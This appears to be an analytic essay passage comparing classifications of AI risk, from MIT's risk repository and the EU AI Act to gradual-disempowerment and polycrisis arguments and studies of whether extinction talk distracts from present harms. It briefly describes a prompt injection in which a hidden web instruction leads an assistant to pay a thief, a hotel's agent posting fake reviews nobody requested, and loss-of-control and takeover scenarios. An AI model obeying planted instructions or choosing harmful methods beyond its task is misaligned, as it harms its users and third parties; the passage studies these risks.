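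*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of AI risks, uses two classifications at once. The project, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues found that some writers sort risks by cause and others by type of harm, and that neither classification can be treated as a subdivision of the other. They also wanted to clear up confusion about terms. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data or that the government isn't watching you, and a company could guarantee the first without affecting the second.

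The causal scheme records three things about each risk:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system makes the decision or takes the action that causes it.
- **Intention:** whether it is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether it occurs before or after deployment, when people start using the system.

Each of the three questions also has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit both answers, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. Harm can count as intentional without malice. A publisher that replaces its translators with software expects them to lose their jobs, so the layoffs are intentional even if the publisher regrets them.

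The scheme by subject has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains divide further into 24 subdomains. Job loss comes under socioeconomic harm, in a subdomain about inequality and worse employment. The next subdomain covers the devaluation of human effort, such as art and writing. The safety domain includes the worry that AI will pursue its own goals against people's wishes, and also the opposite worry, that people might mistreat an AI that can suffer.

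To find the lists, the team searched a large research database and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed up references and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened them with software that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising records up the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. The team had named four key papers in advance as a check, and the software ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different learning model, which brought that paper up within the first two records. In total, they screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

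They adapted their categories of causes from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and their categories of subjects from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. To do this, they sorted risks into the existing categories, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated the process until nearly all of them did. Weidinger's taxonomy had six areas, and they added a seventh because many of the risks that didn't fit concerned AI systems failing or being unsafe.

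By December 2025, people had recommended another 122 documents for the collection, and the team had accepted 31 of them, bringing the total from 43 to 74. The public version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, has the same 24 subdomains but numbers two of them differently. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, while on the website the numbers are swapped. A citation that gives only one of these numbers could therefore refer to either subdomain.

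Slattery and colleagues recommend the subdomains as a checklist for companies and auditors. This is probably their best use, since the average list in the collection covers only 8 of the 24. Just 7% of the lists mention the risks of many AI systems interacting, such as collusion or errors that spread from one system to the next. The lists attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and present 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They place 62% after deployment and only 13% before it. The lists seem to neglect risks before deployment, given that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now worry about models their companies haven't released.

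These percentages show how often people have written about a risk, not how dangerous it is. The collection has no information on likelihood or severity. One person sorted each risk, and the team discussed difficult ones. Nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

### When it arrives

People often divide AI risks into near-term and long-term. Ganascia's first two fears look near-term and the third long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) object in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the two labels mix up at least four different things.

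*Capabilities* concern how advanced the AI is. Some researchers study the systems people already use, and others study systems far more capable than any that exist. *Impacts* concern when the effects are felt, which doesn't depend only on how advanced the system is. A present-day system can have effects that last for generations. If courts and banks use biased software for long enough, for example, the resulting inequality might be very hard to undo. *Certainty* concerns how well people understand the problem. Engineers can measure how often a face-recognition program makes mistakes, but there is no way to measure what a superintelligence would want. *Extremity* concerns how bad the harm could be and how many people it could affect.

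All four are matters of degree, so dividing them in two loses a lot of information. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected what falls in between, such as the effects of current AI trends over the next five to ten years. They say most of their own work is on the medium- and long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI, which neither label describes.

The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that Bostrom had never claimed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether people could do anything useful about superintelligence yet. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, addressed that question more directly when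 he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Prunkl and Whittlestone would keep the distinction, but they ask researchers to say which of its meanings they have in mind and why they chose their problem. A researcher may work on present-day discrimination because they believe advanced AI is far off, or they may think it is close but feel a stronger duty to people who are badly off now.

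Events since 2020 have strengthened their case. AI that could match the best experts in every field was then the standard example of a long-term issue, but some forecasters now expect it by 2030. If employers stop training beginners today, the shortage of experienced staff may not appear until the late 2030s. If those forecasts are right, the "long-term" technology would arrive years before the full effects of a "near-term" problem.

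### Who has a legal duty

Lawmakers need a classification that determines what a particular company must do. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the Act's definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

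Bengio and colleagues call a risk systemic if it comes from wide use, whereas under the Act a risk can be systemic because the model is powerful, even if only one person misuses it. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus is therefore misuse for Bengio and colleagues and a systemic risk in EU law. A specialised program that screens job applicants can't pose a systemic risk under the Act, however many employers use it, because it isn't a general-purpose model. The Act deals with hiring software separately, as a "high-risk" use.

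One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, lists examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions weapons, hacking, loss of control, models that copy themselves, threats to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. These examples cover much of Ganascia's second category and part of the third. Unemployment isn't listed by name, though a lawyer might argue that "economic security" covers it.

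Academics who write about systemic risk do include work. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of risk. One is the economy, which includes large effects on the labour market, and another is the concentration of power. They recorded the risks described in the papers but did not judge whether they were plausible.

A company can sign a code of practice for general-purpose models to show that it complies with the Act. The code requires signatories to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which explains how the company identifies dangers and what it will do about them. California requires large developers to publish such frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own promises.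 OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to show how its practices fit both sets of rules, while Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the companies monitor between two and four areas, usually drawn from the same four as in the code. None of these areas is about jobs. The frameworks also omit most of the freedom half of Ganascia's second category, covering manipulation but not surveillance or unfair decisions about individuals. The other areas fall under security and the overtaking of humanity.

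The reasons for these choices are mostly unstated, though OpenAI partly explains its own. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says it tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Mass unemployment could be severe, but it would probably build up over years, and governments could respond with benefits or retraining, so it would fail the last test. A gradual loss of human control might pass that test, because a harm that can't be undone doesn't also have to be sudden. It would be more likely to fail because it is hard to measure.

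Companies have a good reason to leave unemployment out of these frameworks. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps people make a virus, but not whether it will raise unemployment, which depends on what millions of employers and several governments do next. But a reader could easily think the frameworks cover the serious risks of AI, when they cover only the ones a developer can test for.

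A company may also name a risk but have few ways to address it. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were vastly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research directions instead. Cohere, a Canadian company, left out the risk of AI acting or copying itself autonomously, arguing that the studies supporting it were too immature.

### Eight cases sorted four ways

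None of these works classifies all of the following cases, so the placements follow each work's definitions as closely as possible. Several cases could reasonably go elsewhere. For *TASRA*, the harm is assumed to be common enough to affect a whole society.

| Case | Three-part classification | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues, by cause | *TASRA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs after automation | Work | Systemic risk | Human, intentional, after deployment | Diffusion of responsibility |
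| A false face match | Freedom and security | Malfunction | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Worse than expected |
| A theft using a hijacked AI tool | Freedom and security | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | Criminal weaponisation |
| An autonomous weapon | Freedom and security | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | State weaponisation |
| A biased hiring model | Freedom and security | Malfunction | AI, unintentional, other | Worse than expected |
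| Wrong voting information | Freedom and security | Malfunction | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Worse than expected |
| An agent that does harm nobody asked for | Freedom and security | Malfunction | AI, intentional, after deployment | Worse than expected |
| Officials slowly handing decisions to AI | Overtaking | Systemic risk | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Diffusion of responsibility |

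Layoffs after automation are the easiest case to classify, but the answer still depends on scale. A manager who buys software to replace ten clerks expects ten clerks to go, so those layoffs are intentional. No manager plans a national rise in unemployment, so someone might classify that as unintentional. *TASRA*'s tree puts the case under diffusion of responsibility because many companies make the software. If one company made nearly all of it and foresaw the result, the case would fall under wilful indifference.

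**A false face match.** Face recognition is specialised software, so it is strictly outside the scope of Bengio and colleagues, but a wrong match is clearly a malfunction in their sense. Whether it counts as wilful indifference is harder to judge, because that depends on what the maker knew. Makers can estimate beforehand how many innocent people their program will flag in a large crowd. A maker who made that estimate, thought the result would seriously harm the public and sold the program anyway would belong under wilful indifference.

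Suppose a thief hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant reads the page and pays the thief. Bengio and colleagues discuss such attacks in their chapter on malfunctions, because the assistant acts against its user's wishes, and refer readers to the section on cyberattacks for more. Misuse is the better category, since a person wanted the harm and brought it about. For the same reason, the cause is human, even though the assistant made the payment. The case is harder to place in *TASRA*. The assistant's creators meant no harm, so strictly it belongs under "worse than expected", but the drone example suggests that Critch and Russell would accept "criminal weaponisation".

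Bengio and colleagues have no section on autonomous weapons. The harm is deliberate, so misuse is the closest category, though a soldier using such a weapon to defend a city would object to the word "misuse". If a software fault made the weapon hit the wrong house, that would be a malfunction. In the three-part classification, the weapon falls under freedom and security because it threatens people's safety, and it would count as overtaking only if nobody could stop it. *TASRA* handles the case best, because it remains only to determine whether the people behind the weapon work for a state.

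A biased hiring model is a problem of freedom because the applicant's complaint is about arbitrary power. Although it involves hiring, it isn't a problem of work, since the software replaces the recruiter and not the applicant, and the employer still fills the same number of jobs. The risk is hard to classify by timing because the bias usually enters during training and does its damage after deployment. Slattery and colleagues use "other" for risks that span both stages.

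*TASRA* includes a similar story under "diffusion of responsibility". Employers use a free program to reject people it predicts are likely to be arrested. Some of those people can't find work and steal to get by. The police use the same program and arrest them, which makes its predictions seem correct. No single employer or police force causes this cycle. If one company sells the program and expects it to be fair, the case fits better under "worse than expected".

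If a chatbot gives someone the wrong voter registration deadline and she can't vote, none of Ganascia's categories fits the case well. Freedom comes closest, because she loses the chance to act on her own choice, although nobody has gained power over her. If a political party had made the chatbot lie, the case would move to the misuse category, and its cause would be human and intentional.

Suppose a hotel tells an AI agent to raise its ranking on a travel site, and the agent posts fake complaints about the hotel's rivals, which nobody asked it to do. Although the agent chose the method itself, this falls short of overtaking because the hotel can switch it off and nobody has lost control of anything important. Bengio and colleagues likewise separate today's unwanted behaviour from loss of control, though they count both as malfunctions.

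The harm is classed as "intentional" even though the hotel didn't intend it. Slattery and colleagues define intention by whether the result is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the agent pursued its goal by damaging the rivals. If the agent had deleted the rivals' listings by accident, the entry would be "unintentional". Ganascia, who thought that machines have no will of their own, would presumably say that the agent intended nothing.

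**Officials slowly handing decisions to AI.** A ministry lets AI summarise benefit claims, then recommend decisions, then make them. Each step saves money, and ten years later nobody on the staff remembers how to judge a claim. For one claimant, this is a freedom concern. It becomes overtaking if it happens across the whole government and people can no longer take the decisions back. It isn't a malfunction, because every decision might be correct. The cause is human because officials chose each step, but unintentional because they didn't choose the overall result. *TASRA* classes this as diffusion of responsibility, since many ministries and suppliers would each contribute a little and nobody could fairly blame any one of them for the result.

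## Are the three categories well formed?

Six of the eight cases in the table fall under freedom and security, and several could have gone elsewhere. Perhaps the cases were awkward, or perhaps the categories themselves are badly made. People who design classifications usually apply four tests:

- The categories divide things by one feature, the principle of division.
- Nothing belongs in two categories.
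- Everything important belongs somewhere.
- Different people who sort the same items mostly get the same answers.

A well-formed classification can still be wrong for a particular purpose. The ABO blood groups, for example, pass all four tests. They sort people by which of two markers their red blood cells carry, everybody has exactly one group, and laboratories rarely disagree. But using them to decide which emergency patients to treat first would be a serious mistake.

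In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) focus mainly on the purpose of a classification. They wrote for agencies that have to decide which dangers to tackle first, and showed that one environmental risk can go under many headings. If smoke from a coal plant makes people ill, an agency could file the harm under power plants, sulphur oxides, outdoor air or lung disease. Officials who license power plants will want it under power plants, and a health ministry will probably want it under lung disease.

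The choice of categories can also change the ranking. Suppose an agency expects AI to do $50 billion of harm a year through lost work and $90 billion through threats to security. Security ranks first, but if the agency splits it into fraud ($40 billion), hacking ($30 billion) and weapons ($20 billion), lost work moves to the top, even though the expected harms are the same. This is one reason Morgan and colleagues say that defining categories requires value choices.

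They proposed four criteria. Categories should be logically consistent, practical for the organisation managing the risks, fair, and suited to the limits and biases of human thinking. Only the first resembles the usual tests, since the other three depend on who will use the list. Lundberg and Willis (2015) later applied the criteria to dangers such as earthquakes and anthrax attacks in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*. They could have sorted these risks by city, target or economic sector, but sorted them by the source of the harm because the US Department of Homeland Security already planned that way. They concluded that no single approach is right for every purpose.

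### A part of life, two values and an outcome

Ganascia's list fails the first test. Work is a part of life, freedom and security are values, and the overtaking of humanity is an outcome for the species. Because the categories are different kinds of things, a single risk could fall under two of them or all three.

Suppose a warehouse uses AI to time its workers' pauses and dismiss the slowest. This case belongs under work because the job has got worse. It also belongs under freedom because someone with arbitrary power over the workers constantly watches them. The categories overlap because a value such as freedom can be at stake in any part of life, including work.

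Sorting the risks by victim fits Ganascia's list most closely, but the categories still overlap because a worker is also an individual and a member of the human species.

Applying the categories in a fixed order would give each case one place. Any harm that threatens humanity's survival or its control over its future would count as overtaking. Of the remaining harms, those in which somebody has lost work or pay or got a worse job would go under work, and the rest under freedom and security. The warehouse case would therefore go under work. But freedom and security would then be defined only by what the other two categories leave out, and a privacy regulator who looked there for workplace surveillance wouldn't find it.

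The other solution is to let a case have two labels. That wouldn't work for an insurer who wants to pay each claim only once, but someone trying to understand the warehouse would lose nothing by it.

### What the list leaves out

News coverage is a useful check on whether the list misses anything people worry about. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Mowafak Allaham and two colleagues collected links to 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only those from national news outlets rated for political bias, and downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Most of the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls.

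The language model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that discussed AI's effects and summarised the harms in them, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They started from a taxonomy that other researchers had built from government and company policies, but had to add 16 kinds of risk, including environmental damage, over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health and existential risk. GPT-4o sorted the remaining summaries.

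The shares below are percentages of the 16,312 articles. An article that mentions several harms can count towards more than one row. The right-hand column applies Ganascia's categories to the results.

| Harm | Share of articles | Place in the three-part classification |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% | Mostly work |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | Freedom and security |
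| Harm to thinking, feelings and relationships | 14.2% | Partly freedom and security |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% | Freedom and security |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | Partly freedom and security |
| Abusive or dangerous content | 8.3% | Mostly freedom and security |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | Mostly overtaking |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% | None |

Three rows fit the categories badly or not at all: thinking and relationships, bias, and the environment. Between 14% and 29% of the articles mention at least one of them. The share is 14% if the same articles mention all three, and 29% if no article mentions more than one.

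A biased hiring model can fit under freedom and security, but some of the articles were about image generators that sexualise women, and it is hard to say whose freedom or security each picture reduces. Over-reliance on AI arguably weakens a person's autonomy. Someone whose friendships fade because a chatbot is easier company has also lost something, but that loss doesn't fit any of the three categories. Neither does the electricity and water that data centres use.

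Ordinary errors are missing from the table for a different reason. The researchers labelled failures of performance and safety, but GPT-4o recognised them too unreliably to give a meaningful share. An error that injures a patient falls under security, but a chatbot's bad tax advice that costs somebody money doesn't fit any of the three categories well.

These percentages are approximate. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own, they found that it had put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. The percentages also measure how often journalists write about a harm, which doesn't reliably indicate how severe it is. Environmental damage, for example, could be serious but get little coverage because it makes dull news.

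People also disagree about which omissions matter. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental damage in 2.4% of their articles, compared with 0.7% for right-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. African outlets gave existential risk less attention than outlets in any other region.

### Would two people sort the same cases alike?

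Suppose two people sort 100 cases into the three categories and agree on 70. This sounds good, but they would agree on some cases even if they sorted at random. Say each of them puts 40 cases under work, 30 under freedom and security, and 30 under overtaking. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34,

or 34 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

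(0.70 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.36 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.55.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a widely used rule of thumb, 0.55 is "moderate".

The same 70 agreements would be less impressive if one category were much bigger than the others. If both people put 75% of cases under freedom and security, as in the table of eight cases, and split the rest evenly between the other two categories, they would agree on about 59 by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.26. The eight cases aren't a random sample of AI harms, but any fair sample would probably be lopsided too, because the middle category covers so much.

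Nobody seems to have run this test on Ganascia's categories, but the news study gives some idea of what to expect. Its two human sorters agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But they had developed the definitions together and revised them along the way. GPT-4o, which had only the written definitions, did much worse. Perhaps the model was just bad at the task, but it's also likely that the two researchers shared an understanding they never wrote down. Ganascia gave each of his categories about a sentence, so strangers applying them would have to supply most of the definitions themselves.

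### When one category leads to another

Two categories can be distinct even if one causes the other. Doctors list diabetes and blindness separately, although diabetes can cause blindness. Separating them would become a mistake if eye specialists never spoke to diabetes specialists, because treating a patient's blood sugar may be the best way to save their sight.

The best-known argument that Ganascia's categories are causally linked comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Disempowerment is the loss of people's collective ability to steer what happens to them. In most stories about it, machines seize control suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control slowly, without any machine seizing it, roughly like this:

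1. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. This gives people leverage, since they can strike, resign or shop elsewhere. It also gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy and educated even when nobody demands it.
3. AI becomes able to do more and more of what institutions need people for, and competition pushes institutions to use it.
4. Institutions then need people less, so people lose leverage, and institutions have less reason to look after them.
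5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can influence laws and culture.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The argument begins with Ganascia's first category, work, moves to the second, freedom and security, as people come under powers they can't check, and ends in the third, the overtaking of humanity.

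In an invented example of the fourth step, a government gets $80 of every $100 of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and $20 from taxes on company profits. A general strike would threaten most of its income, and good schools partly pay for themselves, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. After automation, $20 comes from people and $80 from profits, so a strike threatens only the $20 and the schools no longer pay for themselves. Ministers may still fund schools out of kindness or because parents vote, but the financial reason has mostly gone.

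### How strong is the argument?

The second step is easy to exaggerate. Pensioners do little paid work, and many governments treat them well because they vote. Oil states offer a rough test, since a government funded by oil needs its people's labour less. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Labour therefore seems to be one of several sources of people's leverage.

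The argument also needs AI to replace a great deal of human work, and the employment data show that this hasn't happened yet.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection applies to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It has some force because AI companies rely on chip factories, power grids, trained engineers and paying customers. If the decline of human institutions damaged these first, progress might stall while people could still recover. But this protection weakens as AI becomes able to do more of the work of making chips, running power grids and engineering.

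A more hopeful objection is that courts, constitutions and property rights will protect people even when nobody needs their labour. Citizens who own shares in the machines, for instance, could live off the dividends. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions protect a weak party by making the strong one lose something in a conflict, so the protection lasts only while that loss is large compared with what the AI can produce. A $1 billion fine deters a company that earns $2 billion but hardly deters one that earns $1 trillion. If somebody else is powerful enough to enforce the rules, people depend on the enforcer's goodwill instead.

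The paper mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that once had a mitochondrion, the part of a cell that usually supplies its energy. The organism lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another chemical pathway that made it unnecessary. The comparison is limited because humans, unlike mitochondria, can anticipate such a change and pass laws about it. The paper's model also shows that if people's productivity grows as fast as AI's abilities, people can stay at least as well off as before without the AI's goals ever matching human interests perfectly.

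People might also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, considers teams of people and AI whose work doesn't reflect what the people value. If these teams outcompete people who work alone, a growing share of important work could drift away from human values, even though a person is still involved in all of it. The study distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

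Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that people would lose bargaining power if AI replaced most of their labour, but it is much less clear that the loss would be permanent. A slow decline gives people years to notice it, and while they still have votes they can tax the machines or break up the companies that own them. Voters have often failed to act on slow problems, though, and the argument holds if they fail to act on this one until their votes no longer count for much.

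### Harms that combine

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, the philosopher who doubts much of the case for a machine takeover, describes another way that lesser harms could lead to disaster. He assumes that no single power comes to dominate the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no machine has unlimited goals. He claims that AI will cause several harms, such as hacking, disinformation, surveillance and unemployment, that these will be much worse together than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe.

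Suppose hackers poison a town's water supply and do $10 million of damage, and in another year a flood of fake news does $10 million of damage. If both happen at once, residents may not believe the warning to stop drinking the water, and the damage could be far more than $20 million. A list that puts the attack under security and the fake news under freedom would not prompt readers to add up the damage, let alone look for combined effects.

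Bales doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He compares himself to NASA engineers, who study how a mission might fail without believing that it will. He also deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, including the chance that it will help defenders more than hackers. One harm can also weaken another, since people who no longer believe anything they read online are harder to defraud. So the model gives us a reason to investigate how harms combine, but it doesn't help us estimate how probable a catastrophe is.

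Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that even the AI of that time might contribute to human extinction. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as drinking does for car crashes. They suggested that AI already affects the information people rely on and the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and that these effects could make old dangers such as nuclear war more likely. They offered this as a hypothesis, with a map of possible causes, and did not measure the size of the effect.

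If they are right, Ganascia's list has another gap. If the chance of nuclear war in some decade were 1%, and faked videos of troop movements raised it to 1.2%, AI would have added to the risk of extinction without any machine replacing or ruling anybody. The cause belongs under security, but the outcome is as bad as anything in the third category. Even the broad reading of "overtaking" doesn't cover this case, because the missiles are no more capable than people, and people launch them.

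### Does a short list have to pass?

Ganascia listed the fears to answer them in a magazine article of a few pages. A general reader can remember three worries but not the 24 subdomains in MIT's repository. Morgan and colleagues say that any practical ranking must group risks into a manageable number of categories, and the same is surely true of a magazine article.

This is a good defence against the complaints that the categories overlap and lack a principle of division. Readers of the *Courier* weren't going to count cases or divide a budget, so it did them no harm that warehouse surveillance could go in two categories.

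It is a weaker defence of the omissions. In exercises that use the ranking method Morgan and colleagues developed, participants usually compare 6 to 14 hazards, because longer lists confuse them. Ganascia could have added errors and bias, environmental damage, and harm to thinking and relationships, and still had only six categories. The editorial in the same issue mentioned racial prejudice in face recognition, so space wasn't the only obstacle. He also wrote that the fears fall into three categories, which sounds like a complete list. He could have avoided most of the problem by writing that they include these three.

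## Does discussing the three together distort the debate?

Nobody seems to have criticised Ganascia's list by name, but many people have criticised lists and debates that mix the same worries. The most common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. Others worry that writers who mock the idea of extinction make fears about jobs and surveillance look exaggerated too. Wages, privacy and extinction may also need such different experts that a single debate handles none of them well.

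### Extinction as a distraction

In spring 2023 two open letters put the dangers of advanced AI in the news. The first called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The second, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and other board members of ELLIS, a European network for machine-learning research, replied in The Conversation. They listed ten problems that they said should come first, including manipulation, biased algorithms, loss of privacy, carbon emissions and the displacement of jobs. This list of "tangible" risks covers much of Ganascia's first two categories, work and freedom and security. They thought his third, the overtaking of humanity, was discussed too much.

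They argued that concentrating on "the more exotic risks" diverted attention from documented problems, ignored the range of views among researchers and caused needless panic, but they didn't tell anyone to stop worrying about those risks. They also described all existing AI as narrow, which hardly fits the models that now prove theorems and write software.

They compared the remote chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence with the billion or so people who live on less than a dollar a day. That reasoning would also justify dismissing biased hiring software, which looks minor beside extreme poverty but which they wanted governments to do something about.

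The complaint also concerns credibility. A list like Ganascia's puts the overtaking of humanity next to unemployment, for which governments publish monthly figures. Readers may assume the evidence for both is about equally good.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint about attention into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

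- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of policy and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

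Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives are prominent too, but they already had power and money, and executives in industries such as tobacco usually played risks down.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer discussion away from present harms and towards future risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. Google might have kept quiet if it had wanted people to ignore such harms.

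Their main example for politicians was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. That example is out of date because Newsom signed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. Two weeks later he also signed a law on companion chatbots, so California addressed both catastrophic risks and a present harm that autumn.

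The second premise holds only if total attention is roughly fixed, so that more attention to extinction leaves less for bias or job loss. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

This is a fair verdict on the evidence, though a lack of evidence for distraction doesn't prove there is none. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.) Their reply is weakest on Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They agree that it emphasised existential risk and say this is normal at international meetings, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But the same few companies' models affect workers and privacy in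 every country, so those subjects are international too.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals in three online survey experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about present dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent.

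Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who had read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much their ratings differed from the control group's, and in which direction.

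| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Capability, on a scale of 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, on a scale of 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, on a scale of 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the 69 effects existed, the usual 5% threshold would produce about

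0.05 × 69 ≈ 3.5

false alarms.

Only the 0.42-point drop in May supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the threshold after the correction. But it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points out of 5 in February and 0.25 in June. In February, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of present harms. This fits the view in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that one worry about AI tends to go with others, but the effect on ratings of present harms was smaller in June. Most likely, reading a few headlines about extinction leaves people's concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

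Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against the claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the existential-risk narrative is an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of power. The paper argues that the public comes to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this, although repeated exposure over several years could have effects that five headlines don't.

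The experiments provide less evidence about credibility. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than present ones, but each group read only one kind of headline. Unlike Ganascia's readers, no participant saw unemployment and extinction side by side.

### Money, staff and laws

A survey participant can rate two harms nine out of ten each, but a regulator with twenty inspectors who sends five to test the most advanced models has only fifteen left for hiring software and face recognition. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore treat Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence about individuals and leave open whether talk of extinction distorts political agendas, funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

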